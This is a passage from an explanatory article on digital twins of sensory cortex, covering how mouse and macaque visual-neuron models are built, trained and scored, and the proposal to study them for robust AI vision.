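# Digital twins of sensory cortex as tools for AI safety

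## What is a digital twin of sensory cortex, and why was it proposed for AI safety?

A digital twin of sensory cortex is an artificial neural network that predicts how individual neurons in an animal's brain will respond to what the animal sees, hears or touches. To make one, neuroscientists typically show an animal many images or films, record the activity of thousands of its neurons, and train the network until its outputs match the recordings. The network can then predict each neuron's response to images the animal never saw. Most twins so far model vision in mice and macaque monkeys. For example, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin of mouse visual cortex trained on recordings from mice watching film clips. In *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, Bai (2025) compares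 a digital twin to a flight simulator because researchers can try an experiment on the model before they try it on an animal.

Neuroscientists developed digital twins to study the brain. In November 2024, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues proposed also using them for AI safety, the field that aims to keep AI systems from doing harm. Their paper, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, is a roadmap of ways neuroscience might help, and digital twins of sensory cortex are its first proposal.

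### Recording neurons and predicting them

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's response to a picture is roughly the number of spikes it fires in the fraction of a second after the picture appears. Researchers measure this in two main ways. One is to insert thin electrode probes into the tissue, which detect the spikes of nearby cells with millisecond precision. The other is two-photon calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, then scan the tissue with a laser microscope that excites the protein only at the point of focus. The glow lags behind the spikes and blurs them together, but the method records many more cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the largest electrode recordings at several thousand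 neurons and the largest calcium recordings in mice at about a million.

Both methods are invasive, so almost all the data come from animals. Functional MRI can be used on people without surgery, but each point in the scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons.

In primates, signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1) and then pass through a series of further areas. V4 lies midway along the pathway for recognising objects, and inferotemporal cortex (IT) lies near its end. A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge or a set of stripes at a particular angle and fineness in one small patch of the visual field. A short formula, the Gabor function, describes this behaviour well. Neurons in V4 and IT respond to curvature, texture and more complicated combinations, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparably general formula for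 them. Much of a twin's appeal is that a large network may still be able to fit a rule that no one can write down. Mice also have a V1, with several smaller visual areas around it.

A digital twin predicts a neuron's response to a stimulus that was not used in training, either as a single number or, for a film, as a series of numbers over its length. Researchers then compare these predictions with the neuron's measured responses. Because neural responses are noisy, the same neuron responds somewhat differently each time a mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model of the clip's effect would miss part of the variation. A twin can predict only the part that the stimulus causes, which is called the explainable variance.

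Wang and colleagues account for noise by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach. If a twin's predictions correlate at 0.45 with a neuron's responses, and noise would limit even a perfect model to 0.60, the normalised correlation is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Other groups report the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), which corrects for noise in a similar way. On either scale, a score of 1 means that the twin captures everything the stimulus contributes to the responses, but not necessarily that it can predict each response exactly.

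### What counts as a sensory twin

Mineault and colleagues define a sensory twin as a model that learns a map

f(i(t)) → s(t)

where i(t) is the stimulus at time t and s(t) is the list of responses of the recorded neurons. The model learns the map from single-neuron recordings, either from scratch or after earlier training on a task such as image recognition, and its training objective is to predict those responses as well as possible. It may take in a few other things that affect vision, such as where the animal's eyes point and how wide its pupils are. And it uses an architecture that can absorb very large datasets.

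Unlike an older kind of brain model, a digital twin must be trained on recordings of neural activity. For about a decade, researchers have known that networks trained only to label photographs, with no brain data, develop internal activity that predicts the responses of visual neurons surprisingly well. In Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the Stanford researcher Dan Yamins describes the change from those networks to ones fitted directly to the brain as a leap from theoretical to empirical science. A task-trained network suggests why neurons respond as they do, since they behave as if optimised for that task. A twin gives up some of that explanation for accuracy, and according to Wang and colleagues, models trained on the large brain recordings now available are starting to outperform task-trained ones.

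People also use "digital twin" for much more ambitious models, such as an *embodied* twin, which covers the entire animal: its senses, the rest of its brain, its body, and the way its movements change what it senses next. The roadmap's examples include a virtual rat, in which a network learned to move a simulated skeleton and muscles to imitate real rats' movements. The network's activity resembled activity in the circuits that real rats use to control movement. A sensory twin has no body and takes no actions, though it could handle vision for an embodied one.

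A *biophysically detailed* simulation is built from a wiring diagram of the brain, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices, and equations for the electrical behaviour of each cell, sometimes down to the opening and closing of individual types of ion channel. Its builders hope that modelling these parts accurately will produce the right activity. A sensory twin has none of these parts. Its artificial units don't correspond one to one to cells, and its connections are set by training.

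Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between simulation and emulation. They define a simulation as matching a system's outputs without necessarily working the same way inside, while an emulation matches them because it implements the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could reproduce the person's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would probably invent one. By this definition, a sensory twin is a simulation. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) call such models "response oracles" and state that they are not mechanistic models of the cortical circuit.

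### Brittle vision, opaque networks

The safety argument draws on two known failures of artificial vision and one method for looking inside networks.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua with changes too small for a person to notice. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, confidently labels it a microwave. An attacker who has the network's internals can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the answer furthest towards "microwave". Without the internals, an attacker can still find changes that work by altering the image repeatedly and watching the output. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in a Go program that plays better than any human.

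An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) failure occurs when a network makes a mistake on an input that differs systematically from its training data. It can happen without an attacker. The roadmap's example is a self-driving car that encounters a child running into the street in a snowstorm while the traffic light is broken. More training data helps, but rare circumstances can combine in too many ways to collect examples of every combination.

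One account of both failures, which the roadmap adopts, distinguishes robust from non-robust features. These features are patterns in an image that help to predict its label. Robust features, such as the outline of a dog's head, still work when the lighting or the camera changes, whereas non-robust features, such as a faint regularity in the pixels, work only on images much like the training set. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on that set, so it doesn't favour robust features, and non-robust ones are far more plentiful.

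*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal units, features and circuits. In one simple technique, mentioned in Weiler's interview, researchers switch off chosen artificial neurons in a language model and see how its behaviour changes, much as neurologists have learned about the brain from patients with damage to one part of it.

### The roadmap's argument

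Fourteen people wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, led by Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience and longevity research. One of them, Andreas Tolias of Stanford, is also the senior author of the mouse twin paper and co-leads a non-profit called the Enigma Project. According to its job notice *Research Engineer*, the project started in August 2024 with $30 million and aims to apply mechanistic interpretability to models of the brain. So the case for twins comes partly from people who build them. That is no reason to dismiss it, and the paper discusses the weak points more openly than one might expect.

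The roadmap starts from the brittleness of artificial vision. The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples and train the network on them. This works up to a point but takes a great deal of computing. The roadmap reports that the most robust networks on two benchmarks of tiny images took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

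People, by contrast, aren't fooled by the altered chihuahua, and someone who has never seen a pink elephant recognises one at once. Proponents credit evolution, which over an immense search selected brains whose built-in biases generalise to the real world. I would put less weight on the adversarial half of this argument than they do, but the out-of-distribution half holds without it.

People resist adversarial images almost by definition, because an altered image counts as adversarial only if people still classify it correctly. Attackers also design the alterations to fool artificial networks, so a fairer test would design them to target the brain's own responses.

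If brains do have a better solution, researchers still need to find out how it works. They can record only some of a living animal's neurons for a limited time, but they can measure every unit in a digital twin, for any stimulus, as many times as they like. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could use mechanistic interpretability on a twin of the entire primate visual system to work out how it builds representations that hold up under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. They could then build the same solution into AI systems.

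The proposal's weak point is the assumption that a twin processes images the way the brain does. Lima and colleagues trained eight twins of mouse V1 on the same recordings, changing only the part of the network that processes the image. Two of them predicted neural activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the team tried to read the angle of a striped pattern, one of eight possibilities, from each twin's internal features, they succeeded 78% of the time with one and 61% with the other. Across all eight twins, better predictors tended to carry more of this information, so predictive accuracy is some guide to a twin's internal features. Still, two twins can make similar predictions by different computations, in which case at most one of them works the way the brain does.

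Predicting neural responses well does not by itself make a digital twin robust. The twin is an artificial network, usually trained on ordinary images, and may have adversarial examples of its own. The roadmap lists "build robust digital twins" as work still to do, and describes no known case of a network being trained purely to imitate neural data at scale and then tested against attacks. It also calls the direct path from neural data to robust AI "rather narrow", and presents principles of brain function that might inspire new algorithms as more promising.

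One attraction of the proposal is that it calls for copying only selected properties of the brain. Humans wage war and favour their own group, and a faithful copy of a human mind might do the same. Perceptual robustness is one property that seems separable from the rest.

### Three uses, filed under robustness

Mineault and colleagues list three ways in which twins of perceptual systems could contribute to safer AI:

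1. They could predict what a person will perceive when faced with a given stimulus, which might help AI systems interact with people.
2. They could yield more robust representations than data augmentation (training on varied copies of the same images) and adversarial training now provide.
3. They could support virtual experiments, and closed-loop ones that go back to the living animal to check the result, on what makes perception robust.

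Predicting human perception is the most distant of these uses because it requires a twin of human cortex and a way to predict what someone perceives from their neural responses. The second use must outperform the best existing defence, not just an undefended network. Virtual experiments are already routine in neuroscience. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using a twin to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than an animal could view. The same paper lists its reliance on predicted rather than measured responses as its main limitation.

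The roadmap sorts its proposals using a scheme that DeepMind published in 2018. *Robustness* means safe behaviour on unexpected inputs, *specification* means getting a system to pursue what its designers meant, and *assurance* means checking that it works as intended. Sensory twins are labelled only "robustness". Other proposals address specification, chiefly one to infer the brain's own reward functions. The chapter on twins touches on specification once, where the authors argue that an AI system which perceives the world differently from people may misread instructions in unfamiliar situations. This argument doesn't address whether the system would be motivated to follow an instruction it understood.

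A later revision of the roadmap added an eighth proposal, an "evolutionary curriculum" for AI, and shortened the title of the chapter on sensory systems. The argument for twins, the robustness label and the three uses did not change. In both versions, the authors identify the main experimental bottleneck as measuring how neurons in a living brain respond to adversarial images.

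## How is a twin built, and from what recordings?

A mouse twin needs to account for more than the film on the screen, because the mouse moves its eyes while it watches, and its neurons respond more or less strongly to the same picture depending on whether it is running or alert. The twin by Wang and colleagues handles each of these factors in a separate module, which makes it convenient to explain one part at a time.

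### What the researchers record

Wang and colleagues recorded from 14 mice. They put a 4-millimetre window in the skull over each animal's visual cortex and fixed its head above a treadmill, where it could run while film clips played on a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye. The mice made the glowing calcium protein only in their excitatory neurons, the cells that stimulate other cells, so the twin leaves out the inhibitory ones. In most sessions a two-photon microscope scanned an area a little over a millimetre across at four depths, about half of it in V1 and half in neighbouring visual areas, while a camera filmed the mouse's eye and a sensor measured the treadmill's speed. Software then estimated each cell's spiking from its glow.

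The film ran at about 30 frames a second, but the microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second. The researchers drew straight lines between the measurements to get a value for every frame, so roughly four out of five of the values the twin is trained to match are interpolated. The twin therefore can't learn much about spike timing on a scale finer than about a sixth of a second.

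### From the screen to a predicted response

The perspective module converts the film to the mouse's point of view by estimating what fell on its retina. If the mouse glances to the left, each patch of its retina receives a different part of the same frame. The module treats the retina as a grid of points on a sphere and the monitor as a flat plane in front of it. A very small network uses the pupil's position in the camera image to estimate how far the eye has rotated around each of three axes. The module then traces a ray from each point on the retina to the monitor and uses the four nearest pixels to calculate the brightness where the ray lands.

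Next, the modulation module summarises the animal's state. It takes in running speed, pupil diameter and how quickly that diameter is changing, since pupils widen when an animal is aroused. A small recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next, condenses these measurements into eight numbers. The model copies these numbers to every location in the image, because arousal isn't tied to any one part of the visual field.

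Both modules have only a small effect on predictive accuracy, which fell by 2.3% when Wang and colleagues removed the perspective module and by 2.8% when they removed the modulation module.

Most of the model's capacity is in the core. Its first stage consists of *convolutions*. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that detects a vertical edge can detect it anywhere. Wang and colleagues use 3D convolutions, whose filters also span several successive frames, so they can detect motion. They shift the filters in time so that a prediction depends only on frames the mouse has already seen. The model has six layers of these filters and shrinks the image along the way, losing fine spatial detail but representing more complicated features.

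The core's second stage is a recurrent network called a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a running memory at each location in the image and updates it at every frame using *gates*, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on. This stage also receives the eight numbers from the modulation module, so the same clip can produce different features for a running mouse and a resting one. For each frame, the core outputs 512 *feature maps*. Each is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each location.

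Wang and colleagues also tried adding attention, the central mechanism of the transformers behind large language models. It made almost no difference with the full training data, and the version with attention did worse when trained on only four minutes of video. They suggest that the version without attention may have built-in assumptions that suit small datasets, or that they may not have tuned the attention version enough.

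Everything up to this point is common to all the neurons in a recording. The readout is where they differ. Each neuron has a position in the feature maps, which corresponds to its *receptive field*, the patch of the visual field it responds to. It also has 512 feature weights, one per map, and a constant called the bias. To predict a response, the readout takes the 512 feature values at the neuron's position, multiplies each by its weight, adds them up with the bias and takes the exponential:

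r = exp(h · w + b)

where h is the list of feature values, w the list of weights, b the bias and r the predicted response.

During training, the model samples each neuron's position from a bell-shaped distribution around the current estimate. If it used only a single point, training would have information only from that point's immediate surroundings and might never find a better position further away. The distribution narrows as training goes on, until each neuron has a single position.

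After training, two coordinates, 512 weights and a bias describe everything specific to one neuron. Wang and colleagues call the weights a "functional barcode". Because some neurons had been recorded more than once, they could check whether the barcode reflects the neuron rather than the session. Weights fitted to the same neuron in different sessions resembled each other more than the weights of different neurons that lay close together did.

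The readout is deliberately simple. It can only mix features from the core, so the core has to do any complicated processing between the retina and the neuron, and it can learn that processing from the recordings of all the neurons.

### One step of training

At first the predictions are poor. Training compares them with the recordings and adjusts the model's numbers a little at a time to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For one neuron at one moment, the loss is

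r − y log r

where r is the predicted response, y is the recorded one and log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events such as spikes. If a neuron fires r spikes on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly y of them, and minimising this loss is the same as making the recorded counts as probable as possible. For any given y, the loss is lowest when r = y.

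A simplified example shows how one step works. Suppose there are only three features instead of 512, and leave out the bias and the exponential. At the neuron's position the features have the values (0.5, 1.2, 0), and the neuron's weights are (2, 1, −1). The prediction is

r = 0.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.2

Suppose the neuron fired 3 spikes. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 1 − y/r, which is 1 − 3/2.2, or −0.36. A negative slope means the loss falls as the prediction rises, so training should raise the prediction.

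The change to each weight is calculated by multiplying the slope by the feature that the weight applies to, which gives −0.18 for the first weight, −0.44 for the second and 0 for the third. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction by a small fraction of that amount. With a fraction of 0.1, the weights become about (2.02, 1.04, −1), and the prediction for the same clip rises from 2.2 to 2.26. The third weight doesn't change because its feature was absent, so the clip provided no evidence about it. Training also passes the same error back into the core, where it slightly changes the filters that produced the features.

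The exponential in the real readout keeps predictions positive. Without it, this neuron's predicted response to a clip containing only the third feature would be −1 spikes.

Squared error, the squared difference between prediction and recording, is a more familiar loss, but it suits spikes badly because a neuron's responses vary more when it fires more. If a neuron fires 20 spikes on average, a response of 23 is unremarkable, yet squared error would have a much steeper slope for that miss of 3 spikes than for the miss of 0.8 in the example above. The Poisson slope for predicting 20 and seeing 23 is only −0.15, less than half the size of the −0.36 in the example. When Wang and colleagues compared the two losses, the Poisson loss did better by 9.6%, a bigger difference than either behavioural module made.

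Training repeats this step about 100,000 times. Each time, the model processes five excerpts of a little over two seconds each and adds up the loss over every recorded neuron and frame. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate on one group of mice and trained the final models on others, so that the settings wouldn't be tailored to the animals in the results.

### One core for many mice

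A recording session yields very little data for learning how a visual system works, because after about an hour the mouse loses interest or the equipment drifts. But Wang and colleagues reasoned that most of what a model has to learn is the same in every mouse, and only the details of individual eyes, habits and neurons differ.

They therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas across eight mice. They trained a single core, which they call the foundation core, on all of these recordings. For each new mouse, they kept the core's parameters fixed and added new perspective, modulation and readout modules, which they fitted to between 4 and 76 minutes of that mouse's responses to video. For comparison, they also trained models of the same design, including the core, on data from the new mouse alone.

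To pass the same level of accuracy in every mouse, models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of recordings, while those with the frozen foundation core needed less than half an hour. This supports the idea that mice share a common set of visual features, at least among laboratory mice watching similar films with their heads fixed. But fitting a new mouse can only recombine features already in the core, so if its neurons respond to something that was absent from the first eight mice's recordings, the frozen core cannot add it.

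### A cubic millimetre of one mouse

Reusing a core is most valuable when researchers can't collect more data, as in MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project that set out to record from a piece of cortex and then map its wiring. According to Weiler, the project's sponsors were the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Tolias was one of the project's leaders.

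The dataset comes from one mouse. Researchers made 14 scans in as short a period as possible, recording how more than 70,000 excitatory neurons responded to natural videos. The neurons lay in a cubic millimetre of tissue that spans V1 and three neighbouring areas. The team then cut that tissue into extremely thin slices, imaged them with an electron microscope and reconstructed the cells. According to Wang and colleagues, the reconstruction includes about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

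Each scan yielded only 33 to 53 minutes of training data, and researchers could not record more after slicing the tissue. Wang and colleagues reused their foundation core, which they had trained on eight other mice, and fitted the remaining modules to each scan. The resulting models were clearly more accurate than models trained from scratch on a single scan. Researchers can now show the animal's twin any stimulus, years after the animal died, and relate a neuron's predicted response to its shape and connections.

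Not every cell in the dataset has both a recording and a matching anatomy, because researchers have to find each recorded neuron again in the electron microscope images. Wang and colleagues had both for 16,561 distinct neurons when they used the barcodes to predict cell types. This large set of matched neurons makes MICrONS especially useful for the safety proposal, because researchers can compare what they infer from a twin with the physical circuit.

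### The Enigma Project

The Enigma Project aims to extend this approach from one model of parts of the mouse visual system to a foundation model of the brain that other researchers could use for many purposes. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes transformers with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and how it behaves. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview about the university's Marlowe computing cluster, says the project aims to model the mouse and primate brain, both as a tool for neuroscience and as a source of ideas for more efficient computer vision.

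Neither of these mentions AI safety. The biography for Tolias's talk at the Foresight Institute comes closer, since it lists AI that is "inherently interpretable" among his goals. So the group is interested in safety, but the project also has other aims, and much of the group's work would look the same without that interest.

The project's largest published model of the mouse is much bigger than the one from 2025 and works differently. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, pooled 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with over 2.3 million neurons in total and more than 150 billion individual measurements of activity. (The *Spotlight* speaks of more than 300 mice, which may be a count of sessions, and of models with several billion parameters. The largest in the paper has 300 million.)

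OmniMouse is a transformer, so it divides neural recordings into *tokens*, much as a language model divides text. Each token is a short stretch of one neuron's activity, tagged with learned labels for the neuron, the session and the mouse. A video network that starts with random weights processes the film, and the model also takes in running speed and pupil measurements.

During training, the researchers hide some of the data and have the model fill it in. When the task is to predict neural activity, the target is always one second of responses from 3,072 neurons. The model may receive the film, the neurons' earlier activity, the activity of other neurons at the same moment, or, often, a combination of these. It can also predict the mouse's running and pupil from its neural activity. The researchers used 119 patterns of hidden and visible data in all.

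This flexibility makes the model more useful to neuroscientists, but only the mode that predicts responses from the film and the animal's behaviour matches the definition of a sensory twin. The activity of neurons in the same piece of cortex rises and falls together for reasons unrelated to the film, so a model that receives some neurons' activity as input can predict the rest more easily. A good score in that case is weaker evidence of how well it models vision.

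Wang and colleagues trained their model only on natural video and kept artificial stimuli, such as moving dots and drifting stripes, for testing. Willeke and colleagues included stimuli of this kind in OmniMouse's training data. That should make OmniMouse a better general model of the mouse, but it leaves fewer kinds of image for testing whether the model generalises.

Large models also have drawbacks. OmniMouse stores a label of 128 numbers for every neuron, which for 2.3 million neurons comes to almost 300 million numbers, before counting the parts that all neurons share. Willeke and colleagues list this growth as a limitation. They also acknowledge that large transformers are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them. This is a problem for the safety proposal, in which twins are useful because researchers can look inside them. Wang and colleagues' readout at least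 shows which part of the image a neuron responds to and which features it combines, while a transformer's label shows neither as directly. The gains in predicting neural activity also nearly stopped at 80 million parameters.

### Twins of macaque cortex

Monkeys are the more interesting animals for AI safety because their visual system is much closer to ours, but they are much harder to record from at scale. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers lowered a thin probe with 32 recording sites into V1 or V4 while a monkey kept its eyes on a small dot. Each trial lasted about two seconds and showed 15 natural images in a row, after which the monkey received juice if it hadn't looked away. One session could include 7,500 to 15,000 different images. In each area, the researchers recorded a few hundred neurons across two monkeys.

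The monkey twins are simpler than the mouse twins in some respects. The monkey holds its gaze still, so the model needs no perspective module, and it predicts one spike count for each image, covering about a tenth of a second after the image starts to affect the neuron. The recordings are electrical, so they measure spikes directly instead of estimating them from fluorescence.

The main difference is in the core. A few hundred neurons and some thousands of images are too little data to train a large network well from random weights, so *Letting the neural code speak* takes its cores from networks that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The V1 core is an early layer of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, which was *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on the neurons' responses. The V4 core is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same design as the classifier that labelled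 a chihuahua a microwave. This core was kept fixed, and only a readout for each neuron was fitted.

After training, the team kept only the neurons whose average responses the twin predicted reasonably well. That left 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, about half of those recorded in V4. The twin likely predicted many V4 neurons poorly partly because their preferences are complex. It may also lack context that affects their responses, such as the parts of the picture outside the crop it receives.

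Other groups have modelled V4 in similar ways. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* covers more than 1,200 neurons, also recorded with probes. The twin in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) covers a stretch of cortex in three macaques, but it predicts the average activity in squares of tissue 90 micrometres wide rather than the activity of single cells. Its builders first adapted a large pretrained vision network to the recordings, then trained a smaller network on the large network's predictions for a large set of extra images, and finally tuned the smaller network on the recordings. This helps when recordings are scarce, but on the extra images the smaller network learns from the large network's predictions rather than from measured brain activity.

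### Learned from the brain or borrowed from a classifier

Image classifiers are a good source for a borrowed core because they have learned from over a million labelled photographs and already predict visual neurons well. When recordings are scarce, borrowing can be the only practical way to get an accurate twin. For many purposes, such as finding which pictures excite a neuron most, it doesn't matter where the features came from as long as the predictions are right.

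The core of the macaque V4 twin comes from an image classifier, and none of it was learned from monkey recordings. The recordings determined only where in the image each neuron responds and which mixture of the classifier's features best matches its responses. This is information about V4, but it doesn't show how V4 computes those features. Researchers who applied mechanistic interpretability to this core would be explaining the classifier, which matters a great deal for the proposal to learn robust vision from the brain.

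The V4 twin would also be a misleading test of whether neural data bring robustness. If it resisted adversarial images, the most likely explanation would be the adversarial training that its ResNet-50 had already received, which is the defence that brain-derived models are supposed to improve on. Crediting the neural data would require comparing the twin with the same ResNet-50 before any neural data were used. The fine-tuned V1 twin is an intermediate case, because the recordings changed its core, but the core started with features from a classifier.

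Borrowing a core also makes it harder to check a twin's predictions on a second model, because two readouts fitted to the same frozen core will share that core's mistakes. The macaque team therefore trained a separate V4 network of a different design, with its own core learned from the neural recordings, and confirmed that images chosen with the first model also had the predicted effect in the second.

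The mouse twins avoid these particular problems because their cores were trained on the recordings from the start. They can still reach good predictions by the wrong computation, the problem that Lima and colleagues' comparison of eight twins raised. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compares the internal activity of Wang and colleagues' model with activity in the mouse. It concludes that the model processes stimuli differently from the animal and is only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics. The Poisson loss does not prevent this, because it compares only the final predictions with the recorded responses.

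## What can current twins predict, and where do they fail?

Most twins do well on new stimuli that resemble their training set, but the safety proposal needs them to be accurate on unusual images too. Mouse twins have done fairly well on new kinds of stimuli, while models of the later visual areas in monkeys have done much worse.

### Correcting a score for noise

Wang and colleagues show each test clip to the mouse several times and average the neuron's responses, which removes some of the noise. The normalised correlation, or CCnorm, corrects for the rest:

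CCnorm = CCabs / CCmax

CCabs is the ordinary correlation between the neuron's average response and the twin's average prediction. (The twin's predictions also differ between repeats, because the mouse's running, gaze and pupil size do.) CCmax comes from the recordings alone:

CCmax = √[ (N × Var(ȳ) − V) / ((N − 1) × Var(ȳ)) ]

Here N is the number of repeats, Var(ȳ) is the variance across test stimuli of the response averaged over repeats, and V is the variance across test stimuli within a single repeat, averaged over all repeats. Averaging the responses shrinks the noise but not the effect of the stimulus, so comparing V with Var(ȳ) shows how large the noise was.

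Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 13 in a single repeat, and 6.25 after averaging four repeats. Then

CCmax = √[ (4 × 6.25 − 13) / (3 × 6.25) ] = √(12 / 18.75) = √0.64 = 0.8

If the twin's predictions correlate at 0.4 with the averaged responses, CCnorm is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) uses squared errors on individual responses instead. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, define it as

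FEVE = 1 − (MSE − σ²) / (Var(y) − σ²)

where MSE is the model's mean squared error, Var(y) is the total variance of the individual responses, and σ² is the noise variance, which they measure from how much responses to the same image differ. The bottom of the fraction is the explainable variance. The top is the part of the model's error that noise can't account for.

The neuron in the example has a total variance of 13, of which 9 is noise and 4 is explainable. If the model's squared error averages 12, then FEVE is 1 − (12 − 9)/(13 − 9), or 0.25.

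A model can have a CCnorm of 0.5 and a FEVE of 0.25 on the same neuron, because FEVE is the square of CCnorm when the model's predictions have the right scale. A CCnorm of 0.7 therefore means the model explains only about half of the explainable variance. FEVE also penalises predictions that rise and fall at the right moments but by the wrong amount, an error that doesn't affect CCnorm.

The amount of noise in the example is realistic. Cadena and colleagues recorded from V1 in two macaques and dropped every neuron for which the stimulus accounted for less than 15% of the variance in its responses, leaving 166 of 262. For the remaining neurons, the stimulus accounted for an average of 28.5% of the variance. Scores like these describe only the neurons that respond reliably enough to be worth modelling.

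Some groups report correlations without correcting for noise, and these can differ greatly from corrected scores. Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024), in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex*, describe their winning entry to one track of Sensorium 2022, a public competition to predict how neurons in mouse V1 respond to photographs. It reached a FEVE of 0.558, and its predictions correlated at 0.600 with responses averaged over ten repeats. Willeke and colleagues score individual responses without correcting for noise, and they list the winner's correlation as 0.33.

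### Mouse twins on familiar and unfamiliar stimuli

Wang and colleagues built twins with their foundation core and tested them on new natural films. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each of four new mice, the twins passed a median CCnorm of 0.65 in every mouse. Models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes per mouse to do the same. On the MICrONS scans, the foundation core raised the median CCnorm from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76, depending on the scan.

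These were large improvements by the standards of the field. Even without the shared core, the model was 25% to 46% more accurate than the previous best model of its kind trained on the same V1 recordings. It also predicted responses in three higher visual areas about as well as in V1, although neurons in those areas respond to more complicated features. But the square of CCnorm is the share of the film-driven variation in a neuron's response that the twin predicts. CCnorms of 0.65 and 0.76 give shares of 42% and 58%, so the twin still misses around half of that variation for a typical neuron.

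Wang and colleagues then tested the twins on five kinds of stimulus that no part of the model had trained on:

- photographs
- drifting Gabors, which are soft-edged patches of moving stripes
- dots that flash at different places on the screen
- noise patterns that move in a consistent direction
- fields of dots that drift, rotate, or stream inwards or outwards, sometimes with only half of them moving together

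The twins with the foundation core did better than models trained from scratch on all five. For the drifting Gabors, they passed a median CCnorm of 0.55 after only 16 minutes of natural film from the new mouse, while the models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. Each Gabor lasted a second and had a random position, direction, stripe width and speed, so the twins could not have done well by predicting only one favourable case.

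The team also checked whether a twin could reproduce a standard laboratory measurement, the orientation a neuron prefers. They showed moving noise patterns to three mice and their twins and compared the results for about 30,000 neurons. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference between mouse and twin was 4 degrees. For the 43% that met a looser threshold, it was 7 degrees. Orientations run from 0 to 180 degrees, so random guessing would give a median error of 45 degrees.

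Wang and colleagues selected these neurons by how sharply tuned they were in the twin, not in the mouse. This is less of a problem because a researcher with only the twin would have to select neurons the same way. The remaining 57% have weaker preferences, so their preferred angles are harder to measure and less informative. A similar test used flashing dots to find where on the screen each neuron responds. The median error was about 2 degrees of visual angle, again for the most selective neurons, but most neurons were not strongly selective for the dots' position.

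Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can make such measurements on a validated twin and save their time with the animal for other experiments. The evidence supports this conclusion for sharply tuned neurons.

The twin's parameters also carry some information about anatomy, even though its training included no anatomical data. A simple classifier given only a neuron's 512 feature weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron came from 68% of the time (chance is 25%), and which of eleven cell types, defined by shape, it belonged to 32% of the time (chance is 9%). Cell types lie at different depths and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been picking up differences in noise. However, a classifier given both depth and the weights predicted cell type better than one given depth alone. An accuracy of 32% is too low to identify individual cells, but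 it suggests that the weights reflect real properties of the neurons and are not just an arbitrary fit to the data.

The Sensorium 2023 competition provides an independent check. According to *Multi-Modal Latent Variables for Cross-Individual Primary Visual Cortex Modeling and Analysis* (2024), its dataset covers 78,853 neurons in ten mice, with about 700 minutes of responses to films. Willeke and colleagues list winning scores of 0.29 on the main track, which used natural films, and 0.22 on the bonus track, which used out-of-distribution stimuli, a drop of about a quarter. These scores are correlations with single responses and are not corrected for noise, so part of the drop could arise because neurons respond less reliably to artificial stimuli.

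Willeke and colleagues' own model, OmniMouse, scored 0.33 and 0.30, which nearly closes the gap. But its full training set included artificial stimuli, so the bonus track may not have been out-of-distribution for it. They also trained a version on only the competition's ten mice, and report that it also beat the earlier models. The design therefore explains some of the improvement, but the 0.30 is weak evidence that OmniMouse generalises to stimuli it has never seen.

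### Monkey models on unfamiliar images

The mouse results look encouraging, but results are worse in the monkey's later visual areas, which matter more for the safety proposal. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded from seven macaques over 109 sessions. Most of their 640 electrodes were in IT, with a few in V2 (the area after V1) and V4. Each monkey held its gaze still while photographs appeared for 83 milliseconds each. The dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains responses to more than 300,000 presentations of 8,233 different photographs of objects, people and animals.

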